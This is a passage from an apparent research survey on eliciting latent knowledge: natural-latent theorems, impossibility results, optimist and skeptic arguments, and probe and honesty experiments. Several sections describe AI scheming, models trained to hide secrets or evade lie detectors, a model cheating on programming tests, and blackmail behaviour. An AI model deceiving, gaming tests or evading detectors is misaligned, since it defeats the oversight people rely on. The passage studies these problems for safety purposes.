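Suppose Alice and Bob are predicting the flips of a coin. Alice believes that the coin has a fixed bias, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Bob imagines an urn that starts with one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails". For each flip, he draws a ball at random, then puts it back with another of the same kind. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, both give the next head a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$, so no sequence of flips can distinguish the two models, even though Bob's contains no fixed bias.

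Wentworth and Lorell asked when Alice can be sure that Bob's latent variables determine hers, whatever latents Bob uses. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two things that both agents can observe, and suppose that the agents assign the same probabilities to every combination of their values. Alice explains the observations with a latent $\Lambda^A$ and Bob with a latent $\Lambda^B$. The theorem uses two conditions:

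$$\text{mediation: } P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

$$\text{redundancy: } \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

Mediation means that the observables are independent once we know the latent. Redundancy means that we can work out the latent from either observable alone. A *natural latent* satisfies both. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. We can work out the temperature very precisely from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about a distant chunk from the detailed motion of the molecules in this one.

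Suppose $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$ both mediate. By the theorem, Alice can guarantee that $\Lambda^A$ is a function of $\Lambda^B$, whichever $\Lambda^B$ Bob uses, if and only if $\Lambda^A$ is also redundant.

To prove the "if" part, fix the value of $\Lambda^B$. This makes $X_1$ and $X_2$ independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But redundancy makes them always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant. So fixing $\Lambda^B$ also fixes $\Lambda^A$.

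For the "only if" part, let Bob choose $X_1$ as his latent. This is allowed because $X_1$ is constant once we condition on it, and so is independent of $X_2$. Alice's guarantee has to cover this choice, so $\Lambda^A$ must be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also choose $X_2$, so $\Lambda^A$ must be a function of $X_2$ too. Together these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

### The coin in numbers

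Few real latents meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also proved an approximate version. It measures uncertainty by entropy, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If a latent $\Lambda$ mediates with error $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$, and someone who sees only one of the observables has at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty about another latent $\Lambda'$, then

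$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

In their worked example, somebody flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Let $\Lambda'$ be the side that came up more often in the opening batch. A person who saw only the later batch would have 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it on average, because the batches rarely disagree unless the coin is nearly fair. The coin's bias mediates exactly, so the theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side. (More careful bookkeeping brings this down to 0.058.)

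The guarantee also covers Bob. The contents of his urn after the first batch hold all the information that batch gives about the later one, so they mediate between the two batches, and he can determine the majority side from them. Alice and Bob can therefore talk about which side the coin favours, although they disagree about whether it has a bias.

However, the majority side is not a natural latent. By a rough calculation, it accounts for only about 0.9 of the about 3.9 bits of information that the two batches share. It still translates because the "if" proof does not rely on mediation on Alice's side. Redundancy makes a concept translatable, while mediation also ensures that the concept captures everything the two observables have in common.

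Satisfying both conditions at once is harder. Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias of a repeatedly rolled die to be an approximate natural latent, and the same should apply to a coin. But no finite number of flips can reveal a coin's exact bias. Suppose Alice rounds the bias to one of ten equal bands between 0 and 1. One batch of flips then leaves about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the band, and the batches still share about 1 bit of information that the band doesn't explain. Narrower bands reduce the unexplained information but are harder to identify from one batch, and longer batches have the opposite effect. So even this textbook example satisfies the definition only approximately.

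### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to every Bob whose latent mediates, however messy his model is. This makes it one of the few positive results in the spirit of the worst-case standard, though its assumptions are demanding.

The agents must agree in their predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, but a powerful AI will predict many things better than people do, including the footage from the vault. Alice can partly avoid this problem by choosing ordinary observables that both sides predict equally well, since the agents are allowed to disagree about everything else.

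They must also divide the world into the same observables. Even when both sides accept a division, the choice affects the theorem's error bound. Wentworth and Lorell point out that the bound is poor if we treat 1,000 rolls of a die as 1,000 separate observables, but should be much better if we treat them as two batches of 500.

A natural latent may not exist. For an exact one to exist, some quantity must have the same value whether we calculate it from $X_1$ or from $X_2$, and the observables must be independent once we know that value. Many correlated pairs of observables share no such quantity, and in those cases the theorem's guarantee applies to none of Alice's latents.

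The "only if" proof also depends on Bob having a peculiar model, which explains two observations by memorising one of them. If we knew that training never produced such a model, Alice might be able to translate concepts that aren't redundant. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this when they call their conditions the most general ones "absent further constraints".

For the SmartVault, the most serious limitation is that the error terms are averages. Let $X_1$ be the camera's footage and $X_2$ the reading of a scale under the diamond. In ordinary operation, each reveals whether the diamond is there. Suppose a thief fools both one time in 10,000. Someone who sees a safe-looking diamond then has only about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about whether it is there, so "the diamond is there" passes as redundant. The theorem still guarantees a translation that is accurate on average for every world model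 it covers, but that translation could fail when the thief fools both sensors, which is exactly the kind of case ELK is about.

Finally, the theorem shows that a translation exists but not how to find it. The function from $\Lambda^B$ to $\Lambda^A$ could be enormous, and a penalty on complexity might then select the human simulator instead.

### Could an automatic method be safe?

Suppose an automatic method for finding translations came with two guarantees. First, its reporter never answers "yes, the diamond is safe" when this is false, although it may wrongly answer "no". Second, when people train the reporter on a set $E$ of cases easy enough for them to label, it correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside $E$. According to an argument from the discussion that followed the ELK report, even these modest guarantees would imply more than is plausible.

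Since a "yes" is always right, people could add the new cases to $E$ and run the method again, giving a growing series of sets, $E_0 \subset E_1 \subset E_2 \subset \dots$. As long as they could always find a suitable predictor, nothing would stop this process before it covered every case. The result would be an oracle that applied the concept "diamond" correctly everywhere, even in situations so unfamiliar that people would have to revise the concept. How people revise a concept depends on what they value, but the labels only recorded where diamonds were, so it is hard to see how the oracle could have learned those values.

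Proponents of this argument concluded that probably no method can provide both guarantees, though they had no formal proof. They saw no obstacle to people working out a network's concepts piece by piece.

One critic showed that the process could go on forever without making meaningful progress. For example, a reporter that decides whether essays are about astrology could learn in each round to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay. It would handle new cases every time but never a difficult one. To rule this out, the method would have to guarantee progress on some fixed share of the remaining cases, which is a much stronger requirement.

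Other critics argued that repeating a procedure cannot create information, so no number of rounds will supply an answer that the original labels don't determine. The proponents replied that the rounds might only be slowly working out what the labels already implied. That is possible, but it leaves open how much easy cases can imply about hard ones.

The most convincing reply was that the argument shifted from cases that have a clear answer to cases that require people to rethink their concepts. Narrow ELK covers only the first kind, and a reporter may answer "ambiguous" in the second. The argument's proponents responded that a reporter would need information about human values even to identify the ambiguous cases. They imagined a surgical robot that turns a dog into its mirror image, molecule by molecule. The dog seems healthy, but it can't digest any food on Earth and will starve. The same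 change would leave a diamond as good as before, so whether mirroring matters depends on what we want from the thing being mirrored.

The example is good, but a narrow reporter could still answer "Will the dog be able to eat?" correctly if somebody thought to ask. Narrow ELK relies on people and their assistants to think of such questions, and the argument doesn't show that they would do this well.

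A more direct argument doesn't rely on repetition. Two concepts can match on every case in $E$ and differ on some case outside it, so a reporter that must never be wrong has to refuse to answer there. This argument applies only to absolute guarantees. One proponent objected that it would make all machine learning impossible, because a classifier trained on cats and dogs might always have been meant to learn some other distinction, but ordinary machine learning comes with no such guarantee.

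### An impossibility theorem without any mismatch

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use a theorem to make a similar point about training in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe the AI's situation with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes are facts about the world, the AI's decisions and its reward, and whose arrows show which nodes influence which. Changing the probabilities at some nodes represents a distribution shift, a change between the inputs the system was trained on and those it later receives.

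Friedl and colleagues distinguish honesty from truthfulness. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable one according to the AI's own world model:

$$\Pr{}_{\text{AI}}(Y = y \mid \text{observations}) \ge \Pr{}_{\text{AI}}(Y = \hat{y} \mid \text{observations}) \quad \text{for every } \hat{y}$$

A football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time will sometimes make an honest call that is false. But if an AI has enough information to identify the right answer and is capable enough to use it, its honest answer is the same as the correct one. Developers might therefore hope to train an honest AI by rewarding correct answers.

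However, an evaluator has to decide which answers are correct. If an engineer labels code as correct or faulty, an AI could learn to report either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would conclude. Friedl and colleagues call the second kind of AI an *evaluation simulator*, which generalizes the human simulator to any evaluator. They prove two results about it.

If the engineer makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every AI that earns the maximum reward under all distribution shifts is an evaluation simulator. This conclusion is harsher than the view of Christiano and colleagues, who thought that a good training method could tolerate a few errors. The difference comes from requiring the maximum reward. The theorem would not apply to an AI that gave up a little reward to answer honestly.

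If the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some on other code, training *may* still produce the evaluation simulator instead of the intended AI. Both perform perfectly on the training distributions, so any training strategy that does not distinguish between AIs with perfect training performance cannot exclude the simulator.

The theorem shows that rewarding behaviour can't guarantee honesty unless something else favours one of the equally rewarded solutions. This could be a penalty on how the reporter computes its answers, or a natural tendency of gradient descent to find one solution before the other. The theorem doesn't give a probability for either outcome, and despite the paper's title, it doesn't show that eliciting latent knowledge is impossible.

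Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers have the same set of variables and that every question names one of them. This removes ontology mismatch, so finding the translation is trivial, but training can still go wrong. Even if developers completely solved ontology identification, in the sense of matching variables, they would still have to get the AI to use the match.

### Learning from mistaken feedback

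Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume the same kind of fallible evaluator but reach a more hopeful result. They propose modeling the evaluator's mistakes. If we know what a person believed the AI had done, we can interpret their feedback as a response to that belief rather than to what actually happened.

Let $\lambda(\xi)$ be a list of numbers that describes how strongly each feature the person cares about is present in a course of events $\xi$. Let $\varepsilon(o)$ be the corresponding list that the person believes after making an observation $o$, and let $R$ be the value the person places on each feature. The true value of the events and the person's feedback are then

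$$G(\xi) = \lambda(\xi) \cdot R \qquad\qquad G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \varepsilon(o) \cdot R$$

We want to know $G$ but only see $G_{\text{obs}}$. If we know $\lambda$ and $\varepsilon$, we can look for an $R$ that fits the feedback. This determines $G$ uniquely when every possible $\lambda(\xi)$ is a weighted sum of the beliefs $\varepsilon(o)$ on which the person has given feedback.

The table, adapted from one of Lang and Forré's examples, shows what an evaluator believes about five blocks of code. Block D contains a security vulnerability that the evaluator misses.

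| Block | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0 (truly 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With feedback on blocks A to D only, the column for vulnerabilities contains only zeros. Any value for vulnerabilities fits this feedback equally well, so an AI might conclude that people like them. Block E, where the evaluator notices the vulnerability, removes the ambiguity. Suppose the evaluator scores D at 1 and E at −4. The value of a vulnerability must then be −5, which makes the true score of D −4. The feedback on D was wrong, but comparing it with the feedback on E helped to correct it.

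In practice nobody can write down a person's features or beliefs exactly. Lang and Forré show that a substitute will do if it *covers* the true model, meaning that it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model can. Suppose an AI has its own features $\hat\lambda$, along with a version $\hat\varepsilon$ of those features that imitates what the person believes. The AI's model covers the human's if there is a linear map $\Psi$, which turns each human feature into a weighted sum of the AI's features, such that

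$$\Psi\hat\lambda(\xi) = \lambda(\xi) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Psi\hat\varepsilon(o) = \varepsilon(o)$$

If these equations hold, $\lambda(\xi) \cdot R = \hat\lambda(\xi) \cdot \Psi^{\mathsf T} R$, and the same is true of the beliefs, so the values $\Psi^{\mathsf T} R$ on the AI's features reproduce both $G$ and the feedback. The map only has to exist, because developers could fit values directly to the AI's features without finding out which of them correspond to "diamond".

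This would avoid much of the work of ontology identification and make use of the human simulator, which is otherwise a threat. Developers would deliberately model the evaluator's beliefs and use that model to discount the evaluator's mistakes. The approach might even handle an attack that exploits unfamiliar properties of transistors, because people wouldn't need to understand the attack as long as they had sometimes seen a diamond go missing and said they disliked it.

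However, the theory makes strong assumptions. What people value must be a weighted sum of features, and the theory does not yet allow for maps that are only approximately right. The AI's features must also include everything the person cares about, even things the person can't detect. Lang and Forré suggest taking $\hat\lambda$ from the internal activations of a large pretrained network, since other researchers have found that many human concepts are represented linearly there.

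They consider $\hat\varepsilon$ the most speculative part. They suggest prompting the network to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it in the hope that it shares the evaluator's blind spots. But a network can imitate a person's answers without its internal features changing to match the person's beliefs. And if the mismatch is messy, so that "the diamond is gone" corresponds to some complicated function of the AI's variables, there would be no linear map to rely on.

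## What does the typical-case approach claim, and what have its experiments shown?

Researchers who accept the typical-case standard expect serious ontology mismatches to be rare in the systems people actually build. They think a network that learns from human data will mostly learn human concepts, and that ordinary training can usually get it to base its answers on the information it has learned. Experiments partly support this view. Simple methods often recover most of the information a model has learned to misreport, but they do worse on harder questions and on some kinds of false answers.

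### Prosaic alignment

*Prosaic alignment* is research that assumes developers will build advanced AI with methods much like today's. Christiano made the case for it in 2016, when he estimated at least a 10% chance that such methods would produce artificial general intelligence without any new idea about how intelligence works. He argued that researchers could start at once, because they could already describe roughly how such a system would be trained, and building it would teach them little that they needed for alignment research.

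Even if the right approach depends on some missing detail, such as the network's architecture, researchers can still bet on the most likely possibility. If that possibility has a probability of one in four, knowing the answer in advance would make their work at most four times as efficient.

Some researchers at MIRI replied that nobody could align a system like this without first understanding intelligence much more deeply. Christiano thought they might be right, but that no argument for their claim came close to being rigorous, since a rigorous argument would have to rule out every approach anyone might try.

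Prosaic alignment is not the same as the typical-case standard, since the ELK report combined prosaic assumptions with a worst-case demand.

### Two reasons for optimism

Christiano and colleagues described two beliefs that seemed to lie behind most optimism about alignment in 2021. One was that ELK would be easy, even for arbitrarily intelligent systems, because it would be enough to train a reporter on easy questions or use some other method, such as *interpretability*, the study of what networks compute internally. They found this plausible at first sight because the predictor already has to understand the situation, and translating that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer a question.

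The other belief was that ELK would be a real problem for superintelligent systems, but that developers could delay building them. Developers would instead train weaker systems on tasks that people can break into understandable pieces, then use those systems to help solve alignment. Christiano and colleagues had met nobody who thought ELK could be a real problem in practice and still safely remain unsolved forever.

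Rohin Shah and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated a version of this plan in late 2021. Shah argued that many imperfect methods raise the level of intelligence at which AI becomes catastrophic, and that they might work for long enough. For example, a system that only proposes plans can cause a disaster only if its plans are too complicated for the people carrying them out to notice the danger. Yudkowsky replied that any AI able to make a real difference to alignment research would already be dangerous, because the work requires such a powerful system. Shah expected AI's shallow rules of thumb to deepen gradually, and thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change.

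### Alignment by default

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) gives a more detailed argument that ordinary training might succeed. It has three premises:

1. A network can't keep track of every molecule, so to predict the world it has to use summaries of the information that matters at a distance. "Tree" is one such summary.
2. "Human" is another, and human values are part of the information it contains. A network trained to predict will therefore probably represent human values in some simple way, for example as a direction in its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input.
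3. When developers then train the network on human feedback, it can score well by using this representation.

On the typical-case view, a network may end up pursuing human values without any special effort by its designers. Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction would have a simple representation of human values and, if they did, a 10–20% chance that the rest would go well. Multiplying these gives 7–14%. Wentworth's overall estimate was about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

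Most of the doubt therefore concerns whether training would *use* the representation. Feedback is only a proxy for what people value. It has to be good enough that representing human values helps the network predict it, but noisy enough that the network never learns to predict it better by modelling how people give feedback. Wentworth warned that there might be no data that satisfies both conditions.

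Wentworth also gave the best reply to the argument. If developers try many training methods and keep the models that seem to behave well, they select for models that *look* aligned, and nothing in this process would detect the deception. This is the same problem as the human simulator, with the developers in place of the people who label the footage.

Quintin Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) defends a similar premise against a comparison with evolution. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet people use contraception. Pope argued that this happened because our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't make them want it directly. AI systems do encounter human values in their training data, which weakens the comparison, but a system can have a concept of what people want and still pursue something else.

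### Does training favour simple, human-like solutions?

When several solutions fit the training data equally well, which one training finds depends on the method's *inductive bias*, its tendency to find some solutions rather than others. Optimists think this bias usually favours the solutions we want.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope defended this view in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They criticised an argument about *scheming*, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. According to this argument, a great many goals would give an AI a reason to fake good intentions in training, but few would make it behave well sincerely, so training will probably produce a schemer unless there is some reason to expect otherwise.

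Belrose and Pope responded with a parallel argument that has a false conclusion. Their example is a network that learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions give the right answer on every training example. Almost all of them are useless on other pairs. Counting functions this way implies that the network should fail on new problems, but networks trained on this task do generalise.

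Gradient descent could also reach solutions that generalize badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained image classifiers to do well on their training data and badly on other images. The resulting networks were often close, in parameter space, to those that ordinary training finds. In one example, ordinary training still reached 98.5% accuracy on new images. Belrose and Pope concluded that gradient descent is nothing like a random draw from the functions that fit the data, and put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

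The best reply, from the discussion beneath their essay, is that a careful counting argument gives simpler functions more weight. A simple function leaves many of a network's parameters free to vary, so more parameter settings produce it. With this weighting, the argument correctly predicts that networks generalise, but it can still predict misaligned goals if many of them are about as simple as the intended one.

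For ELK, the success of ordinary generalisation is also limited evidence, because it counts against memorisation but doesn't distinguish the human simulator from the direct translator. A network that memorised its training data would fail on held-out examples of the same kind, and researchers would notice. A human simulator would pass, because people label the held-out questions too.

One commenter on the essay mentioned an encouraging experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level. The agent learned to run right whether or not the coin was there. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed this. A little data can therefore be very effective when it separates the intended solution from the unwanted one. In the SmartVault, such data is hard to get for tampering that nobody can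 recognise.

### The optimists' case in 2025 and 2026

In *Alignment will happen by default* (2025), Adrià Garriga-Alonso made one of the boldest recent claims, arguing that models learn from pretraining what people consider good and bad, and that later training easily pushes them towards the good. Each aligned model could then help supervise its successor. As evidence, he observed that models' written reasoning was mostly honest and had never shown them scheming to take over the world, and that they weren't yet able to hide such thoughts.

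Commenters disputed how honest the models were. One had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document and received invented ones that were just what the user wanted. Another replied that this was hallucination rather than lying, since an invented quotation will resemble the one requested. Who is right depends on whether the model had latent knowledge that the quotations were false, and as with ELK, there was no agreed test for that. A third commenter cited Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time even when instructed to report the problem instead.

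Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, defended a more cautious optimism in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). Anthropic measures alignment partly by having one AI invent scenarios that might lead a model to misbehave and another judge the result. By this measure, its models improved greatly during 2025. Fairly simple additions to the training data nearly eliminated one type of misbehaviour, which had included blackmail.

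Leike did not think this showed how to align a superintelligence, but he argued that people may not have to do that directly. In his view, they need an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. Experts can understand the work of a human-level researcher, and if people could eventually have solved the problem, so could the AI. Shah and Yudkowsky debated a similar plan.

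Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, had given the best reply a little earlier, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). Hubinger argued that people can find a fault in a model's work, fix it and check again, but not once the work is too complicated to follow. The misaligned models seen so far had been easy to catch, often because they wrote down their bad intentions. Hubinger supported automating alignment research, but noted that the automated researcher must also be aligned, which might require solving some of the hard problems first. A reader of Leike's essay added that copies of one model would tend to make the same subtle mistakes, so they could not correct one another as independent scientists do.

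Leike agreed that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had nevertheless lowered his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even without further progress on alignment.

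### Searching for truth without labels

Good behaviour in tests is indirect evidence about ELK. A more direct approach is to look inside a network for something that tracks the truth even when the network's answers do not. This is possible because developers have all of the network's parameters, but *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023) warns of a huge gap between having them and understanding what happens inside.

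Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do this without any human answers. If people never supply answers, training can't reward a probe for imitating them. For each yes-or-no question, they gave a language model one version of the text that ended in "yes" and another that ended in "no". They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations and assigns each version a probability of being true. If these probabilities are $p^+$ and $p^-$, the probe has to minimise

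$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The left-hand term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, since exactly one answer is right. The other term penalises the probe for not favouring either answer. A probe that gave both answers a probability of one half would satisfy the left-hand term but still have a loss of 0.25.

Across six models and ten datasets, the probe was about four percentage points more accurate on average than the model's own answers. It also remained accurate when prompts encouraged the model to give wrong answers.

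Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that a probe can satisfy the formula perfectly by tracking any feature that divides the questions in two, such as whether a character called Alice would say yes. When they added Alice's opinion to the text, the probe often detected that opinion instead of the truth. What a person would say is just as consistent as what is true, so a consistency test alone cannot exclude the human simulator.

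### Models with deliberate quirks

Mallen, Brumley, Belrose and colleagues created a test in which the right answer is known. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), they trained models on twelve datasets to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The same models answered correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" instead.

The researchers trained probes on Alice's contexts and tested them on Bob's. This is a good analogue of the ELK problem because a probe for the truth and a probe for what the named character would say fit the training examples equally well, and only the test on Bob's contexts can distinguish them.

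To compare such results, researchers often calculate the share of a gap that a method recovers:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{method's score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

Here the score was the probability of ranking a randomly chosen true statement above a false one. The baseline was the model's score in Bob's contexts, and the ceiling was its score in Alice's. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between them, and 75% when the test questions were harder than those used to train it. Probes worked especially well on the network's middle layers, before the computation had reached the answer. This fits Christiano and colleagues' idea of penalising reporters that depend on what the predictor computes last.

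The result is encouraging because training could have found the wrong probe and mostly didn't. But the model may have learned its errors as a small change to a network that already represented the correct answers. A model that developed its own concepts from the start might not represent the truth in a form that is so easy to probe.

### Tampered measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, used a setup closer to the SmartVault. They built four datasets of texts, each text with several measurements of whether some outcome had occurred. A model learned to predict the measurements. The task was then to determine, in cases where every measurement was positive, whether the outcome was real or the measurements had been tampered with.

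The detectors had access to trusted examples, but not to correct labels for the difficult cases. The best techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but did not reach the highest possible performance. This result is less impressive than the one for quirky models, but perhaps more relevant, because the false appearance comes from the situation and not from a name in the prompt.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

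In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained a large model (the student) on the answers of a much smaller one (the teacher), including its mistakes. The teacher stood in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The baseline was the teacher's accuracy, and the ceiling was the large model's accuracy when trained on correct answers instead. If the teacher scored 60%, the ceiling was 90% and the student scored 84%, the student would have recovered 80% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling.

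On standard language tasks, a GPT-4 model with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap. It recovered nearly 80% when the training objective included a term that favored the student's own confident answers over the teacher's. In predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, ordinary training recovered only about 10%.

A strong model often does better than it would by copying its teacher's mistakes, but how much better depends heavily on the task. Burns and colleagues identified two ways the future problem could be harder. The student may have trouble imitating the small model's mistakes, whereas a very capable AI might easily imitate human ones. The student's pretraining data may also contain correct human discussions of similar questions, but there will be no such discussions of things that no person knows.

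### Secrets, lies and activation oracles

In later experiments, described in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to act on a secret but deny knowing it when asked. One model, for example, wrote replies that suited a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. An AI auditor then tried to guess the secret using various tools, many of which worked better than simply questioning the model. One of the most effective was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue, which requires no access to its activations. This success may show only that the model's training in secrecy was shallow.

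Benchmarks for honesty have been less reassuring. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared what models said in neutral circumstances with what they said under pressure to lie. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) tested lie detectors on more than 70,000 lies and honest answers from four models. The detectors consistently missed some types of lie, especially where the transcript alone didn't reveal that the model was lying, which is where ELK would be most useful.

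Developers could also train models against a lie detector, which might make them honest or teach them to evade it. Garriga-Alonso cites an experiment by Cundy and Gleave (2025) in which such training reduced the rate of lies from 25% to 5%. But in other training runs described in their paper, *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, models learned to evade the detector and lied more than 85% of the time. The outcome depended on the detector's accuracy, how freely the model explored new behaviour, and how strongly training kept it close to the original model.

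The experiments most like ARC's original reporter train one language model to answer questions about another's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models, called oracles, on a variety of tasks. They then tested the oracles on networks that had been further trained to have new knowledge or bad tendencies. The oracles could often describe what had been added, even though the input text didn't mention it and they hadn't been trained on any networks modified this way. They matched or beat the best earlier methods on three of the four main tests.

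### What these experiments can't test

In the experiments with quirks and secrets, researchers chose the hidden fact, either a wrong sum or a user's gender, so they could tell whether a method had found it. In the other studies, researchers didn't always plant the facts, but they still needed answers that people could check. Hubinger considers this ability to check a strength of *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it. Researchers can evaluate attempts to remove the fault because they built it to be detectable.

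The same feature is a serious limitation for ontology identification. Every hidden fact lies within human concepts, and most of the models had learned those concepts from human text. A recovery rate of 89% is therefore evidence about how often a probe finds a human concept that the network already represents. It doesn't measure how often a network will lack a clear counterpart to a human concept, or represent it in a form too complicated for a simple probe.

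A better test would use a fact that a model had discovered in its own terms and that people could independently confirm only later. Researchers could ask a reporter about the fact first, then check its answer. Even this test would cover only facts that people can eventually confirm, while the attack on the SmartVault might exploit one that they never confirm.

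## Do trained networks converge on the same concepts, and are they human concepts?

Researchers can estimate how often a network will lack a counterpart to a human concept by comparing networks with one another and with people. The two comparisons can produce different results, because networks could all converge on an ontology that people find alien, or could differ from one another while each contained most human concepts somewhere.

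Optimists often combine the claim that networks converge on the same concepts with the claim that those concepts are human ones. Wentworth and Lorell introduce their theorem on natural latents by observing that babies learn words from a handful of examples, that networks seem to represent many concepts people can interpret, and that different networks largely agree. They conclude that convergence on shared concepts is, to a large extent, the default outcome.

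### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks are converging on a single statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. Under this hypothesis, a photograph of a cat and the sentence "a cat on a sofa" are both partial records of the same event, and larger networks are better at inferring the event from such records.

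A network represents each input $x$ as a list of numbers, $f(x)$. We can't compare two networks' lists entry by entry, because the order and scale of the entries are arbitrary. Huh and colleagues instead compared which inputs have similar representations in each network. They measured similarity with the *kernel* $K(x_i, x_j) = f(x_i) \cdot f(x_j)$.

As evidence that networks converge, Huh and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers joined the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a simple learned connection. The combined network still worked, even when one of the originals had learned from pictures of objects and the other from pictures of places. Huh and colleagues then compared 78 vision models and found that the models that could solve more tasks were more similar to one another. Better language models also agreed more with vision models about which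 items were alike, although the language models had seen only text.

Huh and colleagues proposed three causes of convergence. As the number of training tasks grows, fewer representations are good enough for all of them, so networks have less room to differ. Larger networks are also more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Finally, networks tend to find simple solutions, and the researchers expected this tendency to grow with size.

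For an idealised world, they could prove convergence. Suppose the world is a sequence of separate events, and each kind of sensor gives every event its own unique reading. A network learns to distinguish readings that occurred close together in time from readings paired at random. With enough data and a mild smoothness condition, its kernel becomes

$$K(x_a, x_b) = \log \frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

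where $P(x_a, x_b)$ is the probability that the two readings occur close together and $c$ is a constant. If they do so three times as often as chance would predict, the logarithm is about 1.1. Renaming the events leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a network that learns from images and one that learns from text end up with the same kernel, up to the constant.

The assumption of unique readings rules out the situation ELK addresses, such as a SmartVault where a safe diamond and a well-hidden theft produce the same footage. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that the proof fails when a sensor loses information, and suggested that networks would then agree only as far as the information they share allows.

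### A toy case

Huh and colleagues mainly measured agreement by *mutual nearest neighbours*. For each of $n$ inputs, we find the $k$ inputs that each network considers most similar to it. If $N_k^A(i)$ and $N_k^B(i)$ are the two sets of neighbours, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

Suppose an image model and a text model each arrange six things along a line, and let $k = 2$. The image model puts the lizard next to the fern because both are green.

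| | Image model: position | Image model: neighbours | Text model: position | Text model: neighbours | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | dog, lizard | 0 | dog, lizard | 1 |
| Dog | 1 | cat, lizard | 1 | cat, lizard | 1 |
| Lizard | 5 | fern, dog | 3 | dog, cat | 0.5 |
| Fern | 6 | lizard, car | 7 | lizard, dog | 0.5 |
| Car | 10 | truck, fern | 14 | truck, fern | 1 |
| Truck | 11 | car, fern | 15 | car, fern | 1 |

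The average overlap is 0.83, but two unrelated models would already score $k/(n-1) = 0.4$ on average. The score also doesn't measure how far apart the items are. If the text model placed the car at 140 and the truck at 150, every set of neighbours would stay the same.

In the comparison of vision and language models, $n$ was 1,024 and $k$ was 10, so chance was about 0.01. The highest score was 0.16, so the models shared between one and two of each item's ten neighbours on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with large differences still to explain.

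### What survives a stricter test?

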